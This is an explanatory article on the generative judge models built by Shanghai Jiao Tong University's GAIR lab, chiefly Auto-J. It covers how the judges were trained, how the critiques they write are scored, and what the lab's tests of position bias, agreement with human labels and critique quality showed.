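# Generative judge models, the scoring of critiques, and weak-to-strong supervision at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's GAIR lab

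## Judge models, critiques and the Shanghai group that studied them

Pengfei Liu leads the Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Between October 2023 and July 2024, the group and its partners published papers on how to grade a language model's answers when no answer key exists, and how to check whether the grading is good. They released open models that grade other models' answers in writing, devised a way to score these critiques, and tested whether a weaker model can help train a stronger one in mathematics.

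### Why open-ended answers are hard to grade

A program can mark a multiple-choice test against a key, but it can't mark an email or a travel plan that way because many different texts would serve equally well. For a long time, researchers handled this by comparing outputs with reference texts. BLEU, a metric for machine translation, and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, count the words and short runs of words that an output shares with a text written by a person. These counts are easy to compute but often misleading. If the reference reads "The shop is not open on Sundays", then "The shop is open on Sundays" shares nearly every word with it but means the opposite, while "Closed every Sunday" is correct but shares no words with it.

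Later metrics such as BERTScore and BARTScore replaced word counts with small language models. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, argues that even these have trouble measuring qualities such as helpfulness and fairness. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GAIR's first judge, Auto-J, argues that BLEU and ROUGE may rank whole systems tolerably over a large test set but still be poor at picking the better of two replies to one question. Developers who train a model on human preferences need that pairwise choice.

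Human graders remain the standard, but they are slow and expensive, and large collections of human judgments are gathered with less care. MT-Bench, a well-known test set from 2023, has expert comparisons for only 80 questions. Its companion, Chatbot Arena, gathered votes on more than 30,000 queries by letting the public vote. Chern, Chern and colleagues (2024) object in *Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?* that such voters follow no common guidelines and may not be accurate on harder tasks.

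### Language models as judges

In 2023 researchers began to use the strongest language models for grading. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe this in their survey as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J receives n candidate answers and returns a result R. With one candidate the result is usually a score. With two it is a choice, often with a tie allowed, and with more it may be a ranking. Comparisons can suffer from position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers usually address this by repeating the comparison with the answers swapped and recording a tie if the two results conflict. The consistency rate is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict after the swap.

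OpenAI's GPT-4 became the default judge. *Self-Judge* (2024), a paper on training a judge without GPT-4's scores, recounts that early studies found a strong correlation between GPT-4's evaluations and people's. But GPT-4 is a closed model that outsiders can use only through a paid interface, and Li, Sun and colleagues objected first to the cost. A sample record in GAIR's *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023), the code and data repository for Auto-J, lists a cost of 0.0473, presumably in dollars, for a single GPT-4 critique. At that rate, a thousand critiques cost about $47, which is little for one experiment but a lot for a team that wants to regrade every intermediate version of a model in training.

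They also object that the company can change the model behind the interface, which makes results hard to reproduce. Grades from March and June may come from different models, and if the model has changed, nobody outside the company can repeat the March grading. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording the dated version they used, as Chern and colleagues did for their December 2023 runs, but this helps only while the company keeps that version available.

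Auto-J is an open judge model that anyone can download and keep. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). GAIR also released a compressed version that needs about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, but warned that it might behave differently from the original. Among earlier open models, PandaLM compared pairs of answers and gave brief explanations, while Shepherd wrote critiques of single answers. Li, Sun and colleagues wanted one model that could do both jobs across many everyday uses and give its reasons at length.

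Auto-J only partly removed the dependence on closed models, however, because GPT-4 wrote the judgments it was trained on. The researchers discarded pairwise examples in which GPT-4 had contradicted the human label, but the reasoning in the remaining examples was still GPT-4's. Auto-J is therefore a fixed approximation of how GPT-4 graded in 2023, and its results are repeatable but not independent of GPT-4's judgment.

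### Critiques, verdicts and the grading of graders

A generative judge is a language model that evaluates an answer by writing an assessment and giving a verdict, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs only a number. A critique is written feedback that points out an answer's faults and often suggests how to fix them. The verdict is the final decision on which answer is better, what rating an answer earns, or, in a judge built for content safety, whether the answer is safe.

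A judge can reach the right verdict and still write a partly false critique. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) includes a school arithmetic problem in which Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. Asked how many John has, a weak model answered 10 + 5 = 15. Suppose a judge returns the verdict "incorrect" with this critique: "The answer overlooks the word 'twice'. John has 30 roommates." The verdict is right, and the critique's first sentence is correct and useful, but its second is false because 2 × 10 + 5 = 25. Someone who trusted the critique would replace one wrong answer with another. Checking each claim in the critique is a small example of meta-evaluation, which means measuring how good an evaluator, or a critique it writes, is.

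In practice, a poor critique can make an answer worse. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports an experiment in which several models revised their answers after reading a judge's comments. All of them improved with critiques from CompassJudger-2, but critiques from another judge of about 7 billion parameters often lowered their scores. CompassJudger-2's developers ran the comparison, so the ranking of the two judges deserves some caution.

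For verdicts, the common yardstick is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a judge's verdict matches the human label. Chern and colleagues write it as

agreement = (1/n) × Σ δ(Eᵢ, Gᵢ)

where Eᵢ is the evaluator's verdict on example i, Gᵢ is the human one, and δ equals 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. Where the possible verdicts are "first", "second" and "tie", a judge that picks among them at random, each equally often, will agree with people about a third of the time. A rate of 50% is thus better than a coin toss would suggest. The same authors also define a coarser measure at the level of whole systems, which checks only whether the evaluator's most frequent verdict across the test set is the same as the human experts' most frequent one. A judge can err on a large minority of examples and still pass that test perfectly.

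When grades are numbers, researchers report correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1 and show how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MetaCritique, GAIR's method for scoring critiques, uses three. Pearson's measures how nearly the paired scores lie on a straight line, and Spearman's does the same with ranks in place of raw scores. Kendall's tau compares how many pairs of items the two graders put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. None of the three detects a grader that is uniformly too generous, so a judge that always gives exactly two points more than the human still has a perfect correlation with the human, even though their scores never match.

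### How a model learns to judge

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its parameters so that outputs like those in the examples become more probable. Fine-tuning on examples written by a stronger model is a form of distillation. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that imitation closes little of the gap to the teacher on tasks that the examples hardly cover. Distillation also mostly benefits models less capable than the teacher, so it offers little to developers training the most capable model.

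Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common variant in this literature, raises the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected text and measures the shift against the model's starting point. The chosen and rejected texts can also be critiques. In *SAFETY-J*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used DPO on pairs of critiques to improve Safety-J, a judge of safety in English and Chinese.

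*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the field moved from clever prompting to fine-tuning and DPO, and then to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the judge reasons its way to a verdict and receives a reward if the verdict is correct. GAIR's judges belong to the middle stage.

### Who checks the checker

Any reader can check the sum about the roommates, but most cannot check a long proof in a specialist's field or a large program with one subtle flaw. A critique of such work is nearly as hard to check as the work itself. A more capable judge may find the flaw, but someone must still decide whether to believe that judge. Yang and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of training. Supervision normally comes from people or from a more advanced model, so a system that exceeds both has neither reliable reference answers nor a better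 teacher. Methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot easily check are called scalable oversight, and other laboratories were working on them before GAIR was.

Critiques are attractive here because they may turn a hard question into easier ones. A person who could not have found an error alone may be able to confirm it once someone points to the line. But this works only if the critique is mostly true and leaves out nothing important, so the quality of critiques also has to be measured. MetaCritique measures it with GPT-4, which supplies the reference answer and the ideal critique and also does the checking. This saves a great deal of human labour on questions that GPT-4 answers well, but when GPT-4 gets a question wrong, the reference is likely to be wrong too, and GPT-4's evaluation of the critique then needs checking as well.

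Judges appear to be weakest where people most need them. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) describe model judges as good at relatively simple matters, such as the quality of a chat reply, but poor at judging answers that involve demanding reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train a judge with 7 billion parameters, and report that it outperformed GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, by 6.7%. So part of the weakness comes from training, but rewarding correct verdicts requires someone to know which verdicts are correct.

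When there is no correct verdict, the choice of judge can decide the outcome. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compares critiques of photographs by people and by six models. For each of 100 online posts, a judge saw the image, the post and two unlabelled critiques, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the one more useful to the photographer. With GPT-4o as the judge, two small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters beat the human critic in 73–81% of pairs. With Gemini-3.1-Pro or Claude-Opus-5, they won only 9–12%. But the judges all ranked every frontier model above both small ones. Taste in photographs has no correct answer, so the gap does not show which judge was mistaken, but a researcher who had used GPT-4o alone would have reported that small models write better critiques than people do.

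### The group and its papers

Liu is a corresponding author of all five GAIR papers introduced so far. Each also lists him as affiliated with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which provided the computing for Auto-J. Junlong Li of Shanghai Jiao Tong University was first author on Auto-J, and Shichao Sun of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University was second. On MetaCritique, Sun was first and Li second. Weizhe Yuan of New York University was third author on both. Yuqing Yang and Yan Ma, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote the weak-to-strong paper with Liu. Yang had earlier helped with the human annotation for Auto-J. Yixiu Liu and Yuxiang Zheng shared first authorship on Safety-J.

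| Date | Work | Subject | Partner institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Li, Sun and colleagues | Auto-J, a general-purpose judge | Hong Kong Polytechnic, New York University, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| December 2023 | GAIR | A smaller Auto-J for Chinese and English | |
| January 2024 | Sun and colleagues | MetaCritique, for scoring critiques | Hong Kong Polytechnic, New York University |
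| January 2024 | Chern and colleagues | ScaleEval, which tests judges with the help of debate among models | Carnegie Mellon University |
| July 2024 | Yang and colleagues | A weaker model supervising a stronger one on reasoning | Fudan University |
| July 2024 | Liu and colleagues | Safety-J, a judge of content safety | Huawei Technologies |

The Auto-J paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. Later papers in the series build on earlier ones. For example, Liu and colleagues reused MetaCritique's scoring for Safety-J. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), which Liu also co-wrote, calls Auto-J the best critique model besides GPT-4 and cites the MetaCritique paper for this. That ranking comes from the lab's own scoring method, so the tests outsiders ran are particularly important.

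There are few signs of further judge or critique models from GAIR in 2025 and 2026. The lab now describes itself as part of the Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII), with joint effort from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It lists among its recent code ResearcherBench, LIMOPro, WindowsAgentArena-V2 and Anole, a model that generates interleaved images and text, but none of these is plainly a judge or a critic. However, GAIR has 43 repositories, and Liu has continued to publish. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, lists 17 papers from January 2025 to March 2026, and that list is incomplete because it omits Safety-J. The lab may well have continued this work in projects with other names, but Safety-J is the last model in the series whose declared purpose is to judge.

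## How Auto-J was built

GAIR trained Auto-J on 4,396 written judgments of language models' answers. Li and colleagues wanted these judgments to cover the many kinds of request that people send to chatbots, whereas earlier open judges had often learned from synthetic questions, online forums or older research datasets. They wrote criteria for a good answer to each kind of request, gathered questions and answers from public datasets, and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

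### Scenarios and criteria

The authors first divided requests into 58 types, which they call scenarios, in eight groups. Summarization and exam questions have three scenarios each. General communication has twelve, including giving advice, role play and planning an event. The remaining groups cover code, rewriting, creative writing, functional writing (such as legal documents and job applications) and standard language-processing tasks such as translation. A scenario called "others" covers requests that don't fit the rest.

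For these scenarios they wrote 332 criteria by hand. One list for everything would have worked badly, since the inventiveness that improves a party plan would ruin a legal contract. The planning scenario has 12 criteria:

| Type | Criterion | What a good plan does |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Clarity | Sets out objectives, tasks and timeline |
| Content | Feasibility | Proposes realistic steps, given resources and constraints |
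| Content | Creativity | Offers new ideas and engaging elements |
| Content | Thoroughness | Covers essentials such as logistics, budget and promotion |
| Format | Structure | Follows a logical order with clear sections |
| Format | Layout | Uses headings, bullet points or tables to help the reader |
| Basic | Completeness of instruction following | Obeys every instruction and explicit constraint |
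| Basic | Accuracy | Makes only correct statements, unless the user wants an opinion |
| Basic | Information richness | Gives detail, examples and citations, unless the user wants a short answer |
| Basic | Harmlessness | Avoids offensive and discriminatory content |
| Basic | Text quality | Is grammatical, fluent and consistent |
| Basic | User intention inference | Makes a reasonable guess at an unclear request and asks for clarification |

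The six basic criteria come from a file that several scenarios share. Most of the 12 criteria would suit any sensible reader, but a few reward appearance and volume, such as layout, which favours headings and bullet points, and information richness, which favours examples and citations. Li and colleagues later dropped the criteria's weights, but the files they released with the model still include them, and a plan's layout has a higher weight (5) than its feasibility (4).

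### Questions, answers and human labels

The questions and answers came from seven public datasets in which each record holds a query, two answers and a human label marking the better answer or a tie. The authors removed non-English records and kept only the first turn of longer conversations. Auto-J was therefore not trained to judge replies that depend on what the user wrote earlier.

Each query then needed a scenario label. This was easy for a dataset with a single purpose, such as OpenAI's collection of summaries, but Chatbot Arena contains many kinds of request. The researchers therefore trained a classifier from LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, to read a query and write the name of its scenario. They first wrote about ten queries per scenario with ChatGPT's help and trained a rough classifier on them. They used it to sort real queries from Chatbot Arena and from ShareGPT, a public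 collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They then took up to 50 of the sorted queries per scenario, corrected the labels by hand, and retrained the classifier on the enlarged set.

The final classifier chose the right scenario for 72.55% of 623 test queries. A wrong label meant that GPT-4 received the wrong criteria. This probably did only modest harm, because many mistakes must fall between related scenarios with similar criteria, and the prompt for comparing answers instructed GPT-4 to ignore any criterion that didn't suit the query.

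### How GPT-4 compared pairs of answers

GPT-4 received the scenario's criteria, the query and both answers, with instructions to name only the criteria on which the answers differed significantly, add any other important differences, and end with a decision. For exam-type questions that need reasoning, GPT-4 first had to work out its own answer. A judge that skips this step can easily accept a wrong solution that is confidently stated.

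The authors discarded pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted the human label, as well as judgments that their program could not convert to a standard layout. They don't report how many they discarded. The label filter probably removed a good many pairs, since GPT-4 matched the human label on only about 62% of pairs in their later test set, although that test used a stricter rule that required the same verdict with the two responses in either order.

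Discarding the pairs on which GPT-4 and the human voter disagree can make the remaining labels more accurate. Suppose there are no ties, each picks the better answer 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. They therefore agree on 62.5% of pairs, and 90% of those agreed verdicts are correct, compared with 75% without the filter. The gain would be smaller if the two tended to make the same mistakes.

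Collection for each scenario stopped at 100 accepted pairs, which kept common requests from crowding out the rest. More than 20 scenarios reached this cap, while code simplification had only one pair. Of the final 3,436 pairs, 2,801 came from Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on responses.

Only 246 of the surviving pairs, about 7%, are ties, so Auto-J had few chances to learn when two answers are equally good. In the later test set, people called 27% of pairs ties. The filter may explain much of the difference. GPT-4 rarely declared a tie when comparing critiques, and if it did so as rarely here, the filter would have removed most of the pairs that people had labelled as ties.

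### How GPT-4 judged single answers

For judgments of single answers, the researchers chose 960 answers from Chatbot Arena, spread across the scenarios. They first gave GPT-4 the criteria, as they had for pairs, but its critiques kept too closely to the list. Without the criteria, GPT-4 wrote shorter critiques that picked up details no criterion covered. The researchers therefore collected one critique of each kind for each answer and had GPT-4 merge them and add a rating from 1 to 10.

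One of these examples is a request for a five-day trip plan for France. The answer covered only four days and scheduled the journey from Paris to the Riviera on the fourth. The critique GPT-4 wrote without the criteria mentioned that Day 5 was missing and that the long journey would use up much of Day 4. The critique it wrote with the criteria mentioned the missing day but not the journey, and added that the plan lacked a timetable, a budget and less touristy sights. The point about the budget closely follows the thoroughness criterion, although the user had not asked about money. The merged critique kept all of these points and gave the plan a 5.

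The prompt limited the first two critiques to shortcomings, so GPT-4 chose each rating with two lists of faults and no account of the answer's strengths. This may be why only 34 of the 960 answers received a 7 or higher. Auto-J learned this severe scale, and when its developers later used it to rate 53 open models, even the best averaged below 5.7. A 6 from Auto-J is a good mark, so its ratings are best read relative to one another.

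Li and colleagues describe no human check on these ratings. Their datasets record which of two answers people preferred, but a preference can't confirm that an answer deserves a 5.

### Why Auto-J does not see the criteria

In early experiments, Auto-J models also received the criteria in their input. They judged poorly and often just paraphrased the criteria. A likely reason is that GPT-4 reused words from the criteria in its judgments, so a model in training could imitate those judgments fairly well by copying from its input.

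The researchers then removed the criteria from Auto-J's training input but kept the judgments that GPT-4 had written with their help. To reproduce a remark about the feasibility of a travel plan, for example, Auto-J had to learn that feasibility matters in plans, because its input no longer listed that criterion. The technique resembles context distillation, in which a model learns to behave as though it had read instructions that are absent from its input.

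Auto-J's input format doesn't include grading criteria, so users don't have to sort their questions into scenarios, and the judge can handle requests outside the 58 scenarios. When Li and colleagues retrained it with some scenarios held out, its performance on them fell only slightly. The drawback is that users can't supply their own criteria in a form Auto-J was trained to use, such as a company's style guide for grading emails.

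### Swapping the answers and training the model

Training Auto-J on GPT-4's judgments risked passing on GPT-4's position bias. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) had reported that when GPT-4 compared the open model Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT, Vicuna's win rate was 51.3% if its answers came first and 23.8% if they came second. To keep this bias out of Auto-J, its developers added a copy of every training pair with the two answers swapped, and exchanged "Response 1" and "Response 2" in the judgment to match. Each winning answer then appeared once in first place and once in second, so position alone never predicted the verdict. Because this doubled the number of pairs, they also duplicated the single-answer examples to keep the proportions the same.

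Swapping did not remove the bias completely, and Auto-J still changed its verdict on about one in six test pairs when the order changed. Auto-J's size may explain part of the remaining bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this bias is pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost absent in models that reason at length before answering.

Auto-J was trained from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the version of Meta's model tuned for conversation. Training ran on eight Nvidia A100 processors and made five passes through the data, in 675 updates of 64 examples each. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rose to 0.00001 over the first 3% of updates and then fell gradually to zero. Each example could contain up to 4,096 tokens, which are words or word fragments. Only errors in the judgment counted in training, so Auto-J learned to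 write judgments rather than to imitate the queries and answers in its input.

Users choose between Auto-J's two tasks by changing the prompt. The pairwise prompt contains a query and two answers, with instructions to identify the key factors that distinguish them and end with a decision of Response 1, Response 2 or Tie. The single-answer prompt contains instructions to write a critique and give a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets. Because the verdict has a fixed format, a few lines of code can extract it.

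GAIR released *autoj-bilingual-6b*, a smaller judge for Chinese and English, on 3 December 2023. Its licence suggests that it was based on Yi, a family of bilingual models by the Chinese company 01.AI. The developers trained it on the original examples and a Chinese translation of them by GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model. Because they had removed all non-English records at the outset, none of the questions in the Chinese half were originally asked in Chinese. They warned that English words sometimes appear in the model's Chinese critiques and that it is weak at code and even basic arithmetic.

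### One judgment, checked against the emails

Li and colleagues illustrate the pairwise format with a request for an email. The user wants to tell the family about flights booked for Thanksgiving, with arrival on November 22 and departure on the 30th. The first draft, by a small open model, is headed "Exciting News", gives the dates, hints at surprises and mentions an attached itinerary. The second, by an early version of Anthropic's Claude, gives the dates with their weekdays, asks whether to bring anything and whether there are plans for meals or activities. The human label favours the second, and so did Auto-J, for five reasons:

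| Factor | Auto-J's case for the second email | Check against the text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It asks about plans for meals and activities | Correct |
| Tone | It is more casual, while the first is formal and serious | Doubtful: the first opens stiffly but is full of exclamation marks |
| Body | It gives more detail, such as the dates, and asks about plans | Both emails give the dates, and the second adds only the weekdays |
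| Personalization | It asks about plans | Correct, but a repetition |
| Information richness | It says more about the trip and asks about plans | Doubtful on the trip, and a repetition |

The question about meals and activities supports four of the five factors, so Auto-J's judgment gives less evidence than its length suggests. The judgment also omits the worst fault in the first email, which refers to an attached itinerary that the user never mentioned. If the user sent that draft unedited, the family would get an email without the attachment it mentions. ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-13B-chat counted the itinerary as a strength and chose the first email. GPT-4 chose the second for much the same reason as Auto-J.

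Auto-J's critique of a grilled salmon recipe has a plainer error. It calls the absence of cooking times a main shortcoming, then quotes the recipe's "5-7 minutes" and "3-4 minutes". It also complains that the recipe doesn't explain how to tell when the fish is done, though the recipe mentions crispy skin and flesh that flakes with a fork. A judge trained to list shortcomings may look for them even where there are few. The authors chose both examples to show Auto-J at its best, so such errors are probably not rare.

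### What the judge inherits

The filter on pairs can remove GPT-4's biases only where human voters don't share them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), model evaluators favoured sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time and people about 50%, so a filter like GAIR's would discard many of the verdicts that flattery had swayed. A preference for polished but inaccurate prose is harder to filter out. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) argues that annotators rely on surface qualities such as fluency because checking facts takes more effort. If GPT-4 and the voter both preferred a fluent but mistaken answer, the pair stayed in the training set, and their agreement made the wrong label look more reliable.

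The filter leaves GPT-4's wording in place, and that wording can also affect a judge. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges trained on GPT-4's judgments tend to rank GPT-4's own answers too high. To separate the effect of the written feedback from that of the verdicts, the researchers kept only examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had chosen the same winner. They concluded that both the feedback and the verdicts contribute to the bias. They did not test Auto-J, but its training data also contains GPT-4's written feedback and verdicts.

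Newer teachers have such leanings too. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Later training doesn't necessarily erase a teacher's influence. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), several judges learned from the written reasoning of different teachers before going through identical reinforcement learning. The choice of teacher still noticeably affected the finished judge.

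## What Auto-J's own tests showed

Li and colleagues tested Auto-J on choosing between two answers, writing critiques and rating answers. They checked its choices against human labels, had graduate students and GPT-4 each compare the critiques, and checked its ratings only against GPT-4's. Auto-J was trained on judgments written by GPT-4, so GPT-4's approval is weaker evidence than people's.

### Choosing between two answers

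The pairwise test contains 1,392 pairs, 24 for each of the 58 scenarios. Where possible, the authors took pairs from the same datasets as the training data, skipping those they had already used. Where a scenario had too few labelled pairs, they had two randomly chosen models answer more queries, then labelled the resulting pairs themselves. Human labellers preferred the first answer in 520 pairs and the second in 499, and judged the other 373 to be ties.

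Every judge compared each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. A verdict counted as correct only if it stayed the same and matched the human label. Under this rule, a judge that guessed at random among the three verdicts would score about 11% (1/3 × 1/3), and one that always chose whichever answer came first would score zero. A judge that always answered "tie" would score 27%, because 373 of the 1,392 pairs had that human label.

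| Judge | Agreement with people | Consistency after swapping | Agreement among consistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3% | 85.9% | 73% |
| Auto-J | 55.0% | 83.4% | 66% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 46.1% | 69.9% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 42.7% | 62.4% | 68% |
| Claude-2 | 42.6% | 63.4% | 67% |
| PandaLM | 38.9% | 66.8% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 29.8% | 48.6% | 61% |
| Always "tie" | 26.8% | 100% | 27% |

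LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the model GAIR trained to make Auto-J, scored only three points higher than a judge that always answers "tie". Training on a few thousand written judgments raised its agreement with people by about 25 points. The margin of error on 1,392 pairs is roughly 2.6 points either way, so chance can't explain that gain, Auto-J's lead over ChatGPT, or GPT-4's lead over Auto-J.

The last column, the first rate divided by the second, shows how often each judge matched the human label when it gave the same verdict in both orders. Auto-J did so 66% of the time and ChatGPT 68%. Auto-J scored higher overall because its verdicts were far more consistent. This doesn't make ChatGPT the better judge, since its consistent verdicts covered only 62% of the pairs, and those were probably the easier ones. But the scoring rule clearly favours a judge trained on swapped pairs. When two verdicts conflict,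 one of them may still match the human label. Averaged over the two orders without the consistency requirement, agreement would have been at most 61.5% for ChatGPT and 63.3% for Auto-J.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in both orders. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent, at 89.4%, yet it agreed with the voters less often than the much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, at 83.0%. Consistency also depends on the questions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 16 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder test. Three of them reversed their verdicts at least 2.4 times as often on JudgeBench, although two frontier models were more consistent there. Auto-J's 83.4% was measured on a mixture of mostly everyday requests, so it might not hold for difficult ones.

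The many ties also keep the scores down. A judge that never declares a tie can match at most 1,019 of the 1,392 labels, or 73%. Auto-J matched 765. If none of those matches were ties, it picked the preferred answer in 75% of the pairs that had one. The real figure is probably lower, because some of the matches must be ties, but the paper doesn't report how many. It also doesn't report how often two people would agree on these pairs, so nobody can tell how close GPT-4's 62.3% is to the best attainable score.

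The selection of test pairs may have made the test harder for GPT-4 and for Auto-J, which was trained on GPT-4's judgments. In scenarios with few labelled pairs, the authors had considered all of them for training, so most of the remaining pairs would have been ones they discarded because GPT-4 contradicted the human label. The paper doesn't state whether these pairs could enter the test. If they could, both models would do better on a fresh sample.

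### Weak spots and shifting numbers

Li and colleagues write that Auto-J beat every judge except GPT-4 in every group of scenarios, but their figures show an exception for exam questions. Auto-J agreed with people on 28 of the 72 pairs in that group (38.9%), ChatGPT on 29 (40.3%), and GPT-4 on only 51.4%. The one-pair difference between Auto-J and ChatGPT means nothing by itself, but it shows that Auto-J had no advantage over ChatGPT on questions that need reasoning.

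The headline score also varies slightly. Li and colleagues give 55.0% for Auto-J and 62.3% for GPT-4 in the version of December 2023, but 54.8% and 61.9% in the conference version. Auto-J's two scores differ by two pairs. The discussion in the December version still quotes 54.8% from a table that now has 55.0%. According to the project's repository, *Auto-J* (2023), its maintainers slightly changed the code that extracts verdicts from the written judgments, which probably explains the difference.

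Scores for single groups changed much more. Auto-J's agreement on code is 47.5% in the December version and 59.2% in the conference version, a difference of 14 pairs out of 120, while its scores on creative and functional writing are lower in the conference version. A slight change in extraction code seems too small to explain these differences, particularly as the overall score barely changed. The overall score is safe to use, but the breakdown by type of request is not reliable enough to support a claim that Auto-J is good or bad at judging code.

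### Writing critiques

For the critique test, the authors took four queries from each scenario, 232 in all. For each query, they kept the answer that people had liked less, or a random one if people had called a tie. Auto-J and six other models wrote critiques of these answers. GPT-4 and four graduate students compared Auto-J's critique with each other model's for correctness, comprehensiveness and specificity. They could also judge that neither was significantly better. GPT-4 saw the two critiques in random order.

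| Rival critic | Auto-J's wins–losses (ties), judged by GPT-4 | Auto-J's wins–losses (ties), judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126–104 (2) | 107–84 (41) |
| ChatGPT | 171–56 (5) | 117–43 (72) |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 196–34 (2) | 114–38 (80) |
| WizardLM-13B | 187–38 (7) | 130–28 (74) |
| Vicuna-13B | 180–51 (1) | 160–24 (48) |
| SelFee, an earlier open critique model | 218–13 (1) | 182–22 (28) |

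Auto-J's critiques beat ChatGPT's in 73.7% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged, but in 50.4% when people did. Against GPT-4's critiques, they won 54.3% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged and 46.1% when people did. The authors suggest that GPT-4 paid less attention to the content of Auto-J's critiques because they were clearly structured and easy to read, while people read more carefully and noticed finer differences.

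Most of the gap comes from ties. People often found two critiques equally good, and GPT-4 almost never did. Among the comparisons with a winner, Auto-J beat ChatGPT 75% of the time according to GPT-4 and 73% according to people. Against GPT-4 itself, the figures are 55% and 56%. The paper's explanation could still be right, because a tidy layout would matter most in close cases, where it could turn a tie into a win. But if GPT-4 had a general bias towards a model trained on its output, Auto-J should have won more often under GPT-4 than under human judges against most rivals, even with ties removed. Its win rate under GPT-4 was higher against LLaMA-2-13B-chat (85%, compared with 75% under human judges) but lower against Vicuna (78%, compared with 87%).

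A ranking in the repository gives more reason to suspect that the form of a critique affected how it was judged. GPT-4 compared each model's critiques with ChatGPT's. Auto-J won 73.7% of the time, the bilingual Auto-J with 6 billion parameters won 65.5% in English, and GPT-4 itself won only 58.2%. GAIR warned that the small model was weak even at basic arithmetic, so it is unlikely to have found faults more accurately than GPT-4. But it was trained on the same long, merged critiques as the larger Auto-J, and GPT-4 apparently rated that style above its own.

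The paper also claims a significant advantage over every rival, including GPT-4. People preferred Auto-J's critiques 107 times and GPT-4's 84 times. If the two critics were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten. The advantage depended heavily on the subject. In functional writing and general communication, which include job applications and advice, people preferred Auto-J's critiques 62 times and GPT-4's 17 times. In the other six groups, GPT-4 led by 67 to 45, and its lead was widest in exam questions (8 to 2) and language-processing tasks (25 to 8).

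GPT-4 as judge reached a similar total and picked the same overall winner as the human readers, but it often disagreed with them about which tasks Auto-J's critiques were better on. In functional writing, it favoured its own critiques by 22 to 17, while people had preferred Auto-J's by 27 to 7. In language-processing tasks, it favoured Auto-J's by 23 to 20, against the human readers' clear preference. GPT-4's judgments would therefore have been a poor guide for a developer who wanted to know which kinds of critique needed work.

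Auto-J could match its teacher here partly because GPT-4 wrote its test critiques in a single attempt, without the scenario's criteria or the merging step used for Auto-J's training critiques. The criteria probably helped most with emails and plans, where they list things a critic might forget, and least with a mathematical answer that is simply wrong. This would fit the human results.

### Choosing the best of many answers

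Ratings can improve a model's output without further training. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to the same query, a judge rates each, and the user receives the highest-rated one. Better judges should pick better answers, and the benefit should grow with N if the judge can still tell good answers apart.

To test how well Auto-J picks good answers, Li and colleagues had LLaMA-2-chat-7B and Vicuna-7B each write 32 answers to each of 116 queries. Auto-J and six other raters each chose from the first 8, the first 16 and all 32, and GPT-4 scored the chosen answers out of 10. Auto-J's choices from Vicuna's 32 answers averaged 7.97, compared with 7.66 for the best competing rater, a reward model from the Open-Assistant project. With LLaMA-2 the averages were 8.34 and 8.25. The Open-Assistant model was slightly ahead when choosing from 8 Vicuna answers, 7.51 to 7.49.

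Most of these differences are small, and the authors give no average for answers picked at random, so their figures can't show how much any rater improved on random selection. Ties also complicate the result. Auto-J gives mostly whole numbers and rarely goes above 6, so many of the 32 answers must have shared the top rating. A sample record in the repository begins with three ratings of 6.0. The authors broke ties by taking the answer with the higher output probability, so those choices did not depend on Auto-J alone.

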